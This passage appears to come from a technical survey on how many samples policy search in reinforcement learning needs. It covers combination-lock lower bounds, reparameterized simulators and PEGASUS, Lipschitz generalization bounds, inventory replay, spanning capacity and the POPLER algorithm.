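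But for every method, there is an environment where it needs an exponential amount of data. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) prove this in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, using a noisy version of the lock. At each step the learner is in a good state or a bad one, and the two look the same. The right action leads from a good state to the next good state. A wrong action leads to a bad state, and the learner can't get back to a good one. At the end, the right sequence of actions gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε, and every other sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability ½.

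Since the learner gets no information before the final reward, the problem is equivalent to finding the best of A^H slot machines when one is slightly better than the rest. Telling a payout rate of ½ + ε from one of ½ takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, and there are A^H machines to check, so the total is on the order of A^H/ε². The inequality in the proof implies that, with ε = 0.1 and a randomly chosen secret sequence of ten steps, any method needs at least about 25,000 episodes to have an even chance of naming the sequence. With twenty steps, it needs at least about 26 million.

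In this construction ln|Π| is only H × ln A, which is 6.9 for ten steps and 13.9 for twenty. So no guarantee for arbitrary environments can grow only as a power of ln|Π| and H, the growth one would hope for from supervised learning.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, state the lower bound in a more general form. With S the number of states, there are policy classes for which every method needs a number of samples of order at least

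min( A^H, |Π|, S × A ) / ε².

This holds even with simulator access, where the learner can ask for the outcome of any action in any state. Jia and colleagues call it a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in supervised learning. Each quantity in the minimum corresponds to a strategy that nearly achieves it:

- **A^H:** play at random and reweight the episodes, which also costs a factor of ln|Π|.
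- **|Π|:** run each policy about 1/ε² times and keep the one with the highest average return.
- **S × A:** ignore the policy class and learn the environment, by trying every action in every state often enough to compute a good policy. The known methods need up to H times as many episodes as the bound, and some logarithmic factors.

The lock shows why the number of states matters. Suppose it had a green light that stayed on as long as the sequence was correct. The learner could then tell apart 19 states (ten steps with the light on or off, except that it is always on at the start), and S × A would be 38. Opening the noiseless lock would take at most eleven episodes, because each mistake would reveal the right action for one step. Without the light, the learner knows only the actions it has taken so far. Counting each such history as a state gives 1,023 states and an S × A of 2,046, so learning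 the environment no longer saves episodes.

The theorem concerns the worst policy class, but some large classes are much easier. Jia and colleagues describe a class in which each policy takes action 1 in one state of its own and action 0 everywhere else. With enough states, the minimum in the bound is 2^H, yet on the order of H³/ε² episodes are enough. An episode from any of these policies contains at most one action 1, so with ten decisions only 11 action sequences can occur instead of 1,024. They measure this kind of simplicity with the spanning capacity, which depends only on the policy class.

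### Starting in the middle

Starting some episodes partway through the lock also seems to solve the problem. From the last step of the correct path, the learner can find the final action in two attempts. It can then start one step earlier and repeat, working backwards through the whole sequence in about twenty attempts.

Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, proves that this can fail even when the policy class contains the optimal policy and the extra starting points are well spread, meaning that no policy is more than four times as likely to be in a state as the starting distribution is. The construction adds a second lock in the later steps, only to mask the rewards. If the learner starts at a random state in the first half and continues with any wrong sequence, it receives ½ or 0 with equal probability, however close the sequence is to the right one, so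 it has no partial credit to guide a backward search. It also can't memorize which states are good, because it almost never sees the same observation twice. The required number of episodes still grows exponentially with H.

Under a stronger condition on the starting points, Li reduces the exponent from H to √H. The condition is that, for any state and action, the probability of each next state is at most a constant times its probability under the starting distribution. The method divides the episode into √H blocks, starts episodes at the beginning of each block, and applies importance weights only within blocks. In an episode of 100 two-way decisions, the weights are then 2¹⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Errors can still multiply from one block to the next, and Li proves that no method can improve on √H in general under this condition.

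### Back to a single decision

At H = 1, the number of random episodes needed is A × ln|Π|/ε², up to a constant. This is the supervised sample size multiplied by the number of actions, the same modest increase due to partial feedback as in the contextual bandits of the previous section. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) accordingly treats supervised learning as reinforcement learning with a horizon of 1, two actions, and rewards of 0 or 1.

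With two labels, even the factor A disappears. If the learner guesses "stop" and gets a reward of 0, the label must be "give way". The learner can therefore work out the label from every guess, and the 532 examples from the start of this section are enough. With ten labels, a wrong guess rules out only one of them.

One-step problems are also where importance weighting works well in practice. The factor A^H is 10 for a single choice among ten options, but ten billion for ten such choices in a row. Jiang and Xie report that companies use importance weighting for contextual bandits, and often mix a small share of random choices into the running system so that they can later use its records to evaluate other policies.

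## When can the changing distribution be turned back into a fixed one?

In the two-decision drive from the first section, chance enters at three points. The policy picks a direction at the junction, a parked van may block the right turn, and the policy picks again at the amber light. A computer simulation would normally draw a random number at each point, but it could draw all three before the car moves. These numbers, u₁, u₂ and u₃, are each uniform between 0 and 1. The car turns right if u₁ is at most 0.8, the van blocks the road if u₂ is at most 0.1, and the car drives on at amber if u₃ is at most 0.5. If the numbers are 0.62, 0.45 and 0.30, the car turns right, gets through and reaches the sign. With the same numbers, a policy that turns right with probability 0.5 turns left, because 0.62 is more than 0.5.

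This way of writing an episode is reparameterization. The noise ξ, here the three numbers, has a distribution that does not depend on the policy. Once ξ and π are given, nothing random remains, so the episode is a deterministic function τ = g(ξ, π), and

J(π) = the expected value of R(τ) when τ comes from D_π

= the expected value of R(g(ξ, π)) when ξ comes from its own fixed distribution.

The distribution no longer depends on the policy, which now appears only in the quantity being averaged, as the predictor does in supervised learning. A learner can therefore draw ξ₁, …, ξ_n once, compute every policy's average return on these draws, and choose the policy with the highest average. This is empirical risk minimization, with a noise draw in place of a labelled photograph and −R(g(ξ, π)) as the loss. For the 1,024 policies of the previous section, the same 532 draws are enough to estimate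 all the returns to within 0.1.

The amount of computing does not fall, because the learner still has to simulate about 545,000 episodes, one for each policy on each draw. In the noisy lock, the right sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others does so with probability 0.5. Suppose the simulator gives the reward whenever a random number is below the relevant probability, and the learner may set that number. If the learner sets it to 0.55, the right sequence always gives the reward and the others never do. The learner then needs at most 1,023 runs to find the right one of the 1,024 sequences, while a learner without this control needs 25,000 or more. However, each further step in the lock doubles the number of sequences to try.

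If the environment and the reward are smooth, the learner can search faster by differentiating the return on each draw:

gradient of J = the expected value of the gradient of R(g(ξ, π_θ)).

The policy gradient in the earlier sections uses only the size of the reward. This gradient also uses the reward's slope, which shows whether a slightly different action would have been better. However, the learner needs derivatives of the environment to compute that slope.

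### Choosing the next state with Gumbel noise

Many environments have a list of separate states instead of a continuous range. Wang and colleagues reparameterize these with the Gumbel-max construction. For every possible next state s′, the simulator draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes G(s′) = −ln(−ln u), which follows the standard Gumbel distribution. The next state is then the one with the largest value of

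G(s′) + ln p(s′ | s, a).

Suppose a right turn leads to a traffic jam with probability 0.1 and a left turn does with probability 1/3, and otherwise the road is clear. The calculation below uses uniform draws of 0.4 for the clear road and 0.7 for the jam.

| Next state | Noise G | G + ln p, turning right | G + ln p, turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.087 | −0.018 | −0.318 |
| Traffic jam | 1.031 | −1.272 | −0.068 |

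On this draw, a right turn leads to the clear road and a left turn leads to the jam. The policy affects the result only through the action, which determines p.

The construction also gives the right probabilities. After a left turn, the outcome is a jam if the jam's noise exceeds the clear road's noise by more than ln(2/3) − ln(1/3) = ln 2. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + e^x), which is 1/3 when x = ln 2.

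### Trajectory trees and scenarios

Two older methods also use one sample to evaluate every policy, but they have different simulator requirements. In the trajectory tree method of Kearns and colleagues, the learner needs access to a simulator to sample one outcome of each of the two actions from the starting state. It does the same from both resulting states and continues until the end of the episode. Any policy then follows a single path through the tree, and the rewards along that path give one unbiased estimate of the policy's return.

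A tree for ten decisions takes 2,046 calls to the simulator, so 532 trees take about 1.1 million. With twenty decisions, a single tree takes 2.1 million. The number of trees needed grows much more slowly with the number of decisions. Two policies can earn different returns on a tree only if they choose different actions at some node. A policy class with VC dimension d can label the roughly m × 2^H nodes of m trees in at most (em × 2^H/d)^d ways, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The logarithm of this bound grows only linearly with H. The learner can also add a branch only when a policy it is testing reaches it. Testing one policy on a ten-decision tree then takes ten calls.

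The simulator may have information that the policy does not. In the elevator example of Kearns and colleagues, the simulator tracks how long every passenger has waited, but the policy's only input is which call buttons are lit.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) replaces the tree with a list of random numbers. Its simulator takes random numbers from the learner instead of generating them. Most simulators written as computer programs can work this way, because they already call a random number generator that the learner can replace. A physical robot cannot, even if engineers can reset it to any position. Each sample, called a scenario, consists of a starting state and the random numbers for each step. It implicitly contains a whole trajectory tree, because the numbers determine what would happen after any sequence of actions. For policies with two actions, the number of scenarios needed grows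 only polynomially with the VC dimension and the horizon, however many states the environment has.

Ng and Jordan tested the method on a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal one kilometre away. The policy controlled the handlebars and the rider's balance, and a random shift of the rider's weight disturbed each step. They ran ten searches with 30 scenarios of 500 steps, then tested each policy on 50 rides. The ten policies' median distances ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 km. A ride can be shorter than a kilometre because the goal has a radius of ten metres. Earlier work on the same simulator had reported routes of about 7 km, the shortest about 1.7 km. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fixed scenarios, because Ng and Jordan also used continuous actions and chose the policy's inputs by hand.

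### Overfitting the noise

A learner can overfit a fixed set of noise draws just as it can overfit a fixed set of photographs. For example, a policy could recognise the seventh training drive from its exact starting position and turn left because the van blocks the right turn on that drive, but this would not help it on new drives.

Ng and Jordan show that even extremely simple policies can overfit. In their example, each policy always takes the same action, and every action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has a true value of 0. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each scenario, and each action has its own set of numbers, covering half of that interval, that lead to −1. There are infinitely many actions, and for any finite number of scenarios, some action's set contains none of the numbers drawn, so the policy that takes this action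 has an estimated value of 1. It succeeds in the same way as the lucky coin-tossing predictor in the first section. If the simulator instead returned −1 for every action whenever the number was at most ½, all actions would have the same estimated value, which would converge to 0 as the number of scenarios grew.

How the simulator turns noise into outcomes therefore matters, even when the probabilities stay the same. Ng and Jordan tested this on a grid of 25 squares, where one move in five goes in a random direction. They tried all 65,536 policies on the same scenarios and kept the best. Then they scrambled the noise with a different multiplier for each state-action pair, which left the transition probabilities unchanged. On average, the policies chosen with the scrambled simulator were slightly worse. This is probably because the original simulator turned a given random number into the same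 kind of slip everywhere, so the noise affected different policies in similar ways. With scrambling, the same number has different effects in different states, and a policy can fit those effects by accident.

### Simple policies with complicated returns

The class of functions from noise to return therefore has to be simple. Each function applies the policy and the environment's dynamics repeatedly, which can make this class very complicated even when the class of policies is simple.

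*Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2006) gives an example where only the starting state is random. The state is a number between −1 and 1 and is also the reward. Each policy has a finite list of positive numbers. If the state is on the list, the next state is 0. If the state is any other positive number, the next state is just below 0. A state of 0 stays at 0, and any negative state moves to −1.

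After one step, all policies have almost the same rewards, since every positive starting state has moved to 0 or just below it. After two steps, the starting states on the list are still at 0, while all the others are at −1. The rewards at that point can separate any finite set of starting states in every possible way, so the policy class now contains lookup tables. Bartlett and Tewari prove that for every way of choosing a policy from sampled starting states, there is a distribution of starting states on which it does badly. With γ = 0.9, the chosen policy falls short of the best by about 8.1, which is practically all the reward at stake from the second step on. In another of their examples, the class even has a pseudo-dimension of 1. (The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to functions whose outputs are real numbers.)

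Limiting the amount of computation rules out such cases. Suppose a policy has d parameters, and computing an action, a next state or a reward takes at most k arithmetic operations and comparisons. Bartlett and Tewari show that the class of returns has a pseudo-dimension of at most 4d(6kH + 3), so the number of episodes needed grows about linearly with the number of parameters and the horizon H. With ten parameters, 20 operations and ten steps, the bound is 48,120. A neural network performs at least one multiplication per weight at every step, so with 65,600 weights and episodes of 128 steps, the bound is more than 13 trillion, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

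### A bound for smooth environments

Wang and colleagues limit complexity through smoothness instead. A function is L-Lipschitz if changing its input by a distance x changes its output by at most Lx. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the noise draws for different episodes are independent, that returns lie in a range of length c, and that three functions are Lipschitz:

- The next state changes by at most L_t1 per unit of change in the state, and by at most L_t2 per unit of change in the action, for the same noise.
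- The action changes by at most L_π1 per unit of change in the state, and by at most L_π2 per unit of change in the policy's parameters θ.
- The reward changes by at most L_r per unit of change in the state.

The theorem also allows the test environment to differ from the training environment. On the same inputs, its next states may differ by up to ζ and its starting states by up to ζ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all policies in the class at once, the gap between the average return on the n training draws and the expected return in the test environment is then at most

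Rad + L_r·ζ·Σ γ^t(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1) + L_r·ζ₀·Σ γ^t·ν^t + a term of order c√(ln(1/δ)/n),

where

ν = L_t1 + L_t2·L_π1

and the sums run over the steps t from 0 to H.

The first term, Rad, is the Rademacher complexity of the returns on the noise draws. The second and third terms are the error from changed transitions and changed starting states. Wang and colleagues call this external error, to distinguish it from the intrinsic error of a finite sample. The last term is the ordinary sampling error of an average.

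The constant ν limits how fast two episodes with the same noise can drift apart. If their states differ by x, the environment passes on a difference of up to L_t1·x to the next step. The policy also reacts to the difference, which adds up to L_t2·L_π1·x. Two policies whose parameters differ by a distance y start in the same state, but at every step the change in parameters adds up to L_t2·L_π2·y to the difference between their states. After t steps, the states therefore differ by at most L_t2·L_π2·y·(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1). Multiplying by L_r and adding up the discounted rewards shows that the return changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters, with

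β = L_r·L_t2·L_π2·Σ γ^t(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1).

If the policy has m parameters and θ has length at most 1, Rad is of order β√(m/n).

The sum in β depends heavily on whether ν is above or below 1. Without discounting, its values are:

| ν | Horizon 10 | Horizon 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 41 | about 1,190 |
| 1.1 | about 75 | about 22 million |

When ν is below 1, old differences fade, and the sum grows about linearly with the horizon. When ν is above 1, old differences grow with each step. A small change in the policy can move ν from below 1 to above it. With L_t1 = 0.7 and L_t2 = 0.5, a policy with L_π1 = 0.4 has ν = 0.9, and one that reacts twice as strongly to the state has ν = 1.1.

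However, the formula treats every reaction as if it increased the distance between trajectories. Suppose a car's next position in its lane is its current position plus the steering correction, and the policy steers back by half the distance from the centre. The distance between two cars then halves at every step. But L_t1 = 1, L_t2 = 1 and L_π1 = 0.5, so ν is 1.5, and the bound allows the distance to grow by 50% at every step.

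The exponential growth in Rad is also avoidable. Ng and Jordan had already proved a guarantee for smooth dynamics that depends on the Lipschitz constant only through its logarithm, so the number of scenarios grows polynomially with the horizon even when differences multiply. A similar argument works here. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the policy has ten parameters, and the tolerated error is 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.05. A fine enough grid over the parameters contains, for every policy, a grid policy whose return is within 0.025 of that policy's return on every noise draw. The grid needs at most (120β)¹⁰ policies, to which the union bound applies. The resulting guarantee requires about 24,500 noise draws for β = 1,190 and about 44,000 for β = 22 million. Setting β√(m/n) equal to 0.1 would instead require about 1.4 billion draws in the first case and 5 × 10¹⁷ in the second,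 ignoring constants.

### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on an artificial environment with known, linear transitions. They drew the noise for 128 training episodes and 128 test episodes, each 128 steps long. They trained a neural network policy by differentiating through the whole episode, as in supervised learning. The network's last layer had a temperature setting, and higher temperatures made the action less sensitive to the state.

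Smoother policies generalized better, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. Raising the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000 reduced the gap between training and test returns by 15%, from 0.554 to 0.471, while the experimenters' measure of the network's sensitivity fell by a factor of 67. Making the transitions smoother also reduced the gap slightly.

The size of the network mattered more. The gap rose from 0.204 with 65,600 parameters to 0.418 with 1.1 million, although it dipped to 0.183 at 131,300. Between the smallest and the largest network, √(m/n) quadrupled while the gap only doubled. For the smallest network, √(m/n) is about 23, more than a hundred times the measured gap. The bound is therefore some guide to what increases the gap, but it doesn't predict the gap's size.

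Shifting the transitions widened the gap far more than shifting the starting states. When Wang and colleagues increased the shift in the starting states from 1 to 1,000, the gap stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 with no clear trend. The same increase in the shift of the transitions raised the gap from 11 to 73,300. The change to the start occurs only once, while the change to the transitions recurs at every step. The theorem has the same asymmetry. With ν = 0.9, a horizon of 128 and no discounting, it multiplies ζ₀ by a sum equal to 10 and ζ by a sum equal to 1,190.

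Training was also unstable, and different learning rates led to different policies. The learner knew the environment exactly and always used the same noise, so having to estimate the environment cannot be the only reason reinforcement learning is often unstable.

### Environments that jump

Theorem 1 does not cover environments with discrete states. The Gumbel-max rule picks the largest of several numbers, and a tiny change in one of them can change which is largest. In the example above, the rule picks the jam after a left turn because its number is −0.068 and the clear road's is −0.318. If the probability of a jam fell from 33% to 28%, the rule would pick the clear road with the same noise, and the rest of the episode would change too.

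One remedy, the Gumbel-softmax, replaces the winner with a weighted mixture. At a temperature of 1, the left turn would lead to a state that is 56% jam and 44% clear road, and at a temperature of 0.1, 92% jam and 8% clear road. This makes the return differentiable, but a car can't be in a mixed state, and as the temperature falls, the function approaches the jump it replaces. Wang and colleagues suggest another way to deal with jumps, PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over randomly perturbed policies.

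Some guarantees hold despite jumps. Bartlett and Tewari's result allows comparisons as well as arithmetic, and they show that it covers environments with finitely many states and actions. The scenario method's guarantee for policies with two actions also does not require smoothness.

### Camera images with distractors

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, extend Theorem 1 to policies that act on camera images. An encoder, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called a representation, supplies the policy's input. In testing, a distractor changes the image but not the physical situation, for instance by replacing the background with a video. If the distractor moves the representation by at most ϱ, the bound gains the term

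L_r2·L_π1·ϱ·(1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ),

where L_r2 limits how much the reward changes with the action. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the last factor is about 100. Lyu and colleagues conclude that keeping ϱ small is the most important way to reduce the gap, because the designer cannot control how much the test environment's physics differ from those in training.

The new term probably understates the damage from a distractor. The proof compares the actions with and without the distractor in the same sequence of states. But if a distractor in the image changes a robot's action, it also changes the robot's next state. The action can change by up to L_π1·ϱ, and so the next state by up to L_t2·L_π1·ϱ. This has the same effect as a shift ζ in the transitions, which the theorem multiplies by the much larger sum.

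Lyu and colleagues trained six existing methods on simulated robot tasks with clean images, including making a two-legged figure walk and spinning an object with a finger. They then changed the colours or put videos in the background, and measured how much the representations and actions changed. They report that the results agree with the theory, which predicts smaller changes for methods that generalize well. These tests also kept the sequence of states the same, so they do not measure how errors build up over an episode.

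Lyu and colleagues also checked the smoothness assumption on 10,000 pairs of states. They took the largest ratio of change in action to change in representation as evidence that the policy is Lipschitz. This check can show how sensitive the policy is on those pairs, but it can't confirm the assumption, because any finite set of distinct representations has a largest ratio.

### Where the noise can be replayed

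A learner can test a new policy on old noise only if it can replay that noise. A real car cannot repeat yesterday's drive with a different driver but the same pedestrians and gusts of wind. A simulator can, but its results carry over to the road only if it is accurate.

Inventory management is an exception where real-world data provides reusable noise. A shop decides how much to order each week, but *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) treats customer demand and prices as outside the shop's control. The paper uses this assumption to evaluate any ordering policy on historical data, and proves that the problem reduces to supervised learning.

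Suppose customers wanted 4, 7 and 10 units in three successive weeks, and new stock arrives immediately. A policy that fills the shelf to 5 units every Monday would have sold 4, 5 and 5 units. One that fills it to 8 would have sold 4, 7 and 8. We can calculate both results from the same three demand figures, even if the shop never used either policy. As *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) explains, we can replay the demand but must simulate the stock on the shelf forward for each policy. The record must also show what customers wanted to buy, because sales figures leave out customers who found an empty shelf.

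When the stock calculations are differentiable, replaying the history also provides the direct gradient described at the beginning of this section. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) describes training policies this way.

The form of a policy affects how well it generalizes. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (Xie, 2024) compares two kinds of policy over T periods. The first has a target stock level for each period and orders enough to reach it, so it has T parameters. The second has two parameters, s and S, and orders up to S whenever the stock falls below s. The generalization error of the first kind does not grow with T, while that of the second grows with the logarithm of T. The threshold s may be the reason. A small change in s can move an order from one period to another and alter the stock in every later period, whereas refilling to a target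 tends to erase earlier differences in stock.

Larger systems have parts that respond to the policy and are hard to simulate. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives an example with warehouses in New York and Los Angeles. A customer orders four units. If all ten units in stock are in New York, the order ships from there, but if each city has five, it ships from Los Angeles. The customer's order can be replayed, but the company's software chooses the warehouse based on the stock. Running that software would make the replay exact, but it is too slow for the billions of simulated episodes that training requires. A faster model of the software has to be accurate for stock levels that the old policy never produced, so the coverage problem returns.

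Language models are the easiest case, because most of the noise comes from the developer's computer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the Gumbel-max construction at every step of the answer. Each token in the vocabulary gets a noise number, and the model outputs the token with the largest sum of noise and log-probability. The answer is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the model. This also works for tasks with several turns if the environment is deterministic, as when a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code on fixed tests. If a tool responds randomly, its noise also has to be written separately from the model. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 requires 100 million noise numbers, but a computer can regenerate them all from a single stored seed.

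## Is there a counterpart of the VC dimension for reinforcement learning?

A class of classifiers with two labels is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Empirical risk minimization then needs the fewest samples possible, up to logarithmic factors.

In a 2025 thesis, Li asks whether reinforcement learning can have a similar theory. It would need a number that depends only on the policy class Π and determines, to within powers of H and 1/ε, how many episodes the hardest environment requires. The minimum of A^H, |Π| and S × A, from the lower bound two sections ago, is exponentially too large for the class whose policies each take action 1 in a single state, so it cannot be that number.

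### Counting what the policies can reach

Jia and colleagues propose the spanning capacity of a policy class Π, written C(Π). It is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at a single step of an episode, over all steps and all deterministic environments with the given states and actions. A pair counts if at least one policy in Π reaches it at that step. A deterministic environment has no randomness, so each action in each state always leads to the same next state.

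A contextual bandit has only one decision. A deterministic environment always starts in the same state, so the policies can reach at most A pairs, even if Π is infinite. The table gives the capacity of several classes for ten two-way decisions.

| Policy class | Spanning capacity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All policies on the lock without a light, where the state is the history of actions | 1,024 | Step ten has 512 histories with two actions each |
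| All policies on the lock with a green light | 4 | Each step has at most two states with two actions each |
| Policies that take action 1 in a single state | 11 | The episode contains at most one action 1, at any of ten steps |
| Policies that take action 1 in at most two states | 56 | There are 1 + 10 + 45 sequences with at most two 1s |
| 1,024 threshold policies | 1,024 | The environment can sort them by binary search |

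The last row shows how much the capacity can differ from the VC dimension. A threshold policy observes a number and takes action 1 if the number is at least its threshold. As classifiers, thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can give a smaller number the label 1 and a larger one the label 0. Now suppose the thresholds are 1 to 1,024 and the environment first shows 512. The half of the policies that take action 1 see 256 next, and the others see 768. If the environment keeps halving the remaining policies this way, every policy has taken a different sequence of actions after ten numbers. The reward could follow any one of these sequences, so threshold policies are as hard to learn as the lock.

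Li points out that the spanning capacity of linear policies grows exponentially with the horizon even with two features. Neural networks can also represent thresholds, so the spanning capacity of an unrestricted network class grows exponentially too.

### The capacity is the right number with a simulator

With simulator access, Jia and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed is at least of order C(Π)/ε² and at most of order

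H × C(Π) × ln(|Π|/δ) / ε².

The upper bound comes from the trajectory trees of the previous section. If the learner leaves out branches that no policy in Π would follow, a tree has at most H × C(Π) branches. For the policies with a single action 1, a ten-step tree needs at most 65 simulator calls instead of 2,046.

The lower bound uses the same slot-machine argument as the noisy lock, with C(Π) machines instead of A^H. The machines are the state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach in the deterministic environment where they can reach the most pairs.

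The factor ln|Π| is infinite for infinite classes, so Li replaces it with the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. The spanning capacity measures how many places the learner has to explore, and the Natarajan dimension measures how hard it is to pick the right action from what it finds there. The known upper bound multiplies these two quantities, while the lower bound only adds them, with the Natarajan dimension divided by H. Li does not know whether the lower bound can be raised to a product.

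A worst-case number can greatly overstate the difficulty of a particular environment. An alternative is to count the state-action pairs that are reachable in that environment. If the environment is random, one adds up, over all pairs at a step, the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches each pair. The largest sum over the steps is called coverability, and Jia and colleagues prove that its maximum over all environments is exactly C(Π). Coverability does not determine how many samples an individual environment needs, although they suggested that it might. Li's thesis constructs environments with a coverability of 2 in which every method that knows only the policy class needs exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. Policy search therefore cannot, in general, get by with fewer samples because an environment has little to explore.

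### Whole episodes are not enough

If transitions are deterministic, the same bounds hold for a learner that can only run whole episodes, because it can return to any state by repeating its actions. Jia and colleagues prove that the bounds do not hold when transitions are random. They use an environment made of 2^(2H) combination locks, one of which is chosen at random for each episode. The learner needs about 2^H episodes before it is likely to see any lock twice, whereas a simulator would let it return to the same lock repeatedly.

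In a small fraction of the locks, about ε, following the secret policy throughout raises the probability of a reward from ½ to ¾. In the others, the learner's actions don't affect the probability of a reward. To come close to the best policy, the learner has to open a good share of the locks that matter. It doesn't see the same lock again, so it has to work out the secret policy from attempts on different locks.

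In an ordinary lock, the learner could work out the policy from the transitions, because it would see when a wrong action took it to a bad state. Here every lock has two states at each later step, and a coin toss made in advance decides which one is good, so the learner cannot tell them apart on a single visit. It learns only from the final reward, and each reward gives little information about the many policies that behave differently in other locks.

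The difficult part of the proof is keeping the spanning capacity small. Jia and colleagues choose the policies so that no large group of them takes action 1 in the same ℓ locks. They show that a random choice works with positive probability, but they don't give an explicit list. The resulting class has a capacity of at most order H^(4ℓ+2), but learning it takes at least about 1/ε^ℓ or 2^(H/3) episodes, whichever is smaller. With ℓ = 10, halving ε multiplies 1/ε^ℓ by 1,024, whereas the main factor with a simulator, 1/ε², only quadruples. Since ℓ can be larger still, no fixed polynomial in the capacity, H and 1/ε gives enough episodes for every class. The proof in Li's thesis uses horizons of at least 100,000 steps, so it shows how the number of episodes grows but gives no useful figure for a task with ten decisions.

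### Sunflowers

For a learner that can only run episodes, Jia and colleagues identify a second condition on the policy class that, added to the first, is enough. Π is a (K, D)-sunflower if there is a core of at most K policies, and each policy π in Π has at most D special states, such that for any stretch of an episode that π could produce, either a core policy could also produce it or it passes through one of π's special states after the first state of the stretch.

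The class of policies that take action 1 in only one state is an example. For ten decisions, its core has 11 policies. One always takes action 0, and each of the others takes action 1 at one particular step, whatever the state, and action 0 at all other steps. The only special state of a policy π in the class is the one where it takes action 1. Until π enters that state, it behaves like the policy that always takes action 0. If a stretch starts there, π behaves like the core policy that takes action 1 at that step.

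The algorithm POPLER (Policy Optimization by Learning ε-Reachable States) uses this structure to test all policies on shared data:

1. It runs randomly chosen core policies from the start. These episodes cover everything that π does before it reaches a special state, with importance weights of at most K instead of A^H.
2. It estimates how often each policy reaches its special states. If π reaches one with a probability well below ε/D, ignoring that state changes the estimated return very little.
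3. If π reaches a special state more often, POPLER runs π until it gets there and then switches to a random core policy. This gives it a data set that starts from that state.
4. For each policy, it builds a small model containing only the start, the special states and the end. It estimates the probabilities and rewards between these points from the shared data, and calculates the policy's return from them.

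The spanning capacity limits the number of extra data sets. Each belongs to a state that some policy reaches with probability of order ε/D or more. At any one step, these probabilities add up to at most C(Π), so there are at most about D × C(Π)/ε such states.

The total number of episodes is of order

( 1/ε² + H × D⁶ × C(Π)/ε⁴ ) × K² × ln(|Π|/δ).

This is polynomial but large. For the single-action class with ε = 0.1 and ten decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 133 million episodes, compared with about 100,000 for random play with importance weights. POPLER needs fewer episodes than random play only when there are about 26 or more decisions. Its running time also grows with the number of policies and states, which makes it impractical for large classes.

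Neither condition is enough by itself. In a binary tree, Li gives each possible path a policy that follows it and takes action 0 in all states off the path. This class is a sunflower with a single core policy and H special states per policy, but its spanning capacity is 2^H. Li's thesis left open whether the sunflower condition, or some variant of it, is also necessary, and whether about ε^(−log C(Π)) episodes are always enough, which would roughly match the lower bound. So for learning from whole episodes, there is no known counterpart of the theorem that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

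### More access or more feedback

Extra starting points in the middle of the episode reduce the number of samples needed if Π has a strong property called policy completeness. Roughly, this means that improving a policy in Π by choosing better actions always gives another policy in Π. Li's 2026 paper on such starting points showed that it is not enough for Π to contain the optimal policy.

Combining good starting points with a simulator is more powerful than either one alone. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for environments with a few hidden states that each produce many different observations, as when a robot's camera never records exactly the same image twice. With both, an algorithm can learn efficiently in these environments without assuming that Π contains the optimal policy.

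Better feedback can also remove the spanning capacity from the bound. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose an expert tells the learner these values in every state it visits. Jia and colleagues show that if Π contains the optimal policy, the number of episodes the learner needs then depends only on ln|Π|, H and the accuracy. If Π does not contain it, the learner may again need at least C(Π) samples, even if some policy in Π earns the same return as the optimal one from the start of the episode. Such an expert is rarely available, but a learner can try to estimate Q*, which requires assumptions about the environment.

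### A linear value function is not enough

The simplest assumption is that Q* is linear, meaning that Q*(s, a) is a weighted sum of d known features φ(s, a) with unknown weights. In supervised learning, this would be ordinary linear regression, with a sample size proportional to d. But a reinforcement learner has no samples of Q*, because the return it observes after an action also depends on its later actions, which are not yet optimal.

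*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that learning from episodes can then take exponentially many of them. The construction is roughly as follows. Each action a has a vector v_a of length 1 in d dimensions, and the inner product of any two of these vectors is between −¼ and ¼. With d = 1,000, there can be six million such vectors. The state is the previous action b, and no action can be taken twice in a row. Let q = v_b·v_a + ½, which is at most ¾. One action, c, is the right one, but the learner isn't told which.

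- Taking c gives a reward of q and ends the episode.
- Taking any other action a gives a reward of −q/2. The episode continues with probability q and otherwise ends.
- At the last step, action a gives a reward of q × (v_a·v_c).

The best return from the state after action a is v_a·v_c + ½, so the value of taking a is −q/2 + q × (v_a·v_c + ½) = q × (v_a·v_c). This is linear in the known features q × v_a, with v_c as the unknown weights. The right action is also clearly better than the others, since its value is at least ¼ and theirs are at most 3/16.

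Until the learner tries c or reaches the last step, nothing it observes depends on which action is c. It would have to search six million actions, and it reaches the last step of a 50-step episode less than once in a million attempts. With a simulator, it could go directly to the last step, ask for the rewards of 1,000 suitable actions, and solve for v_c.

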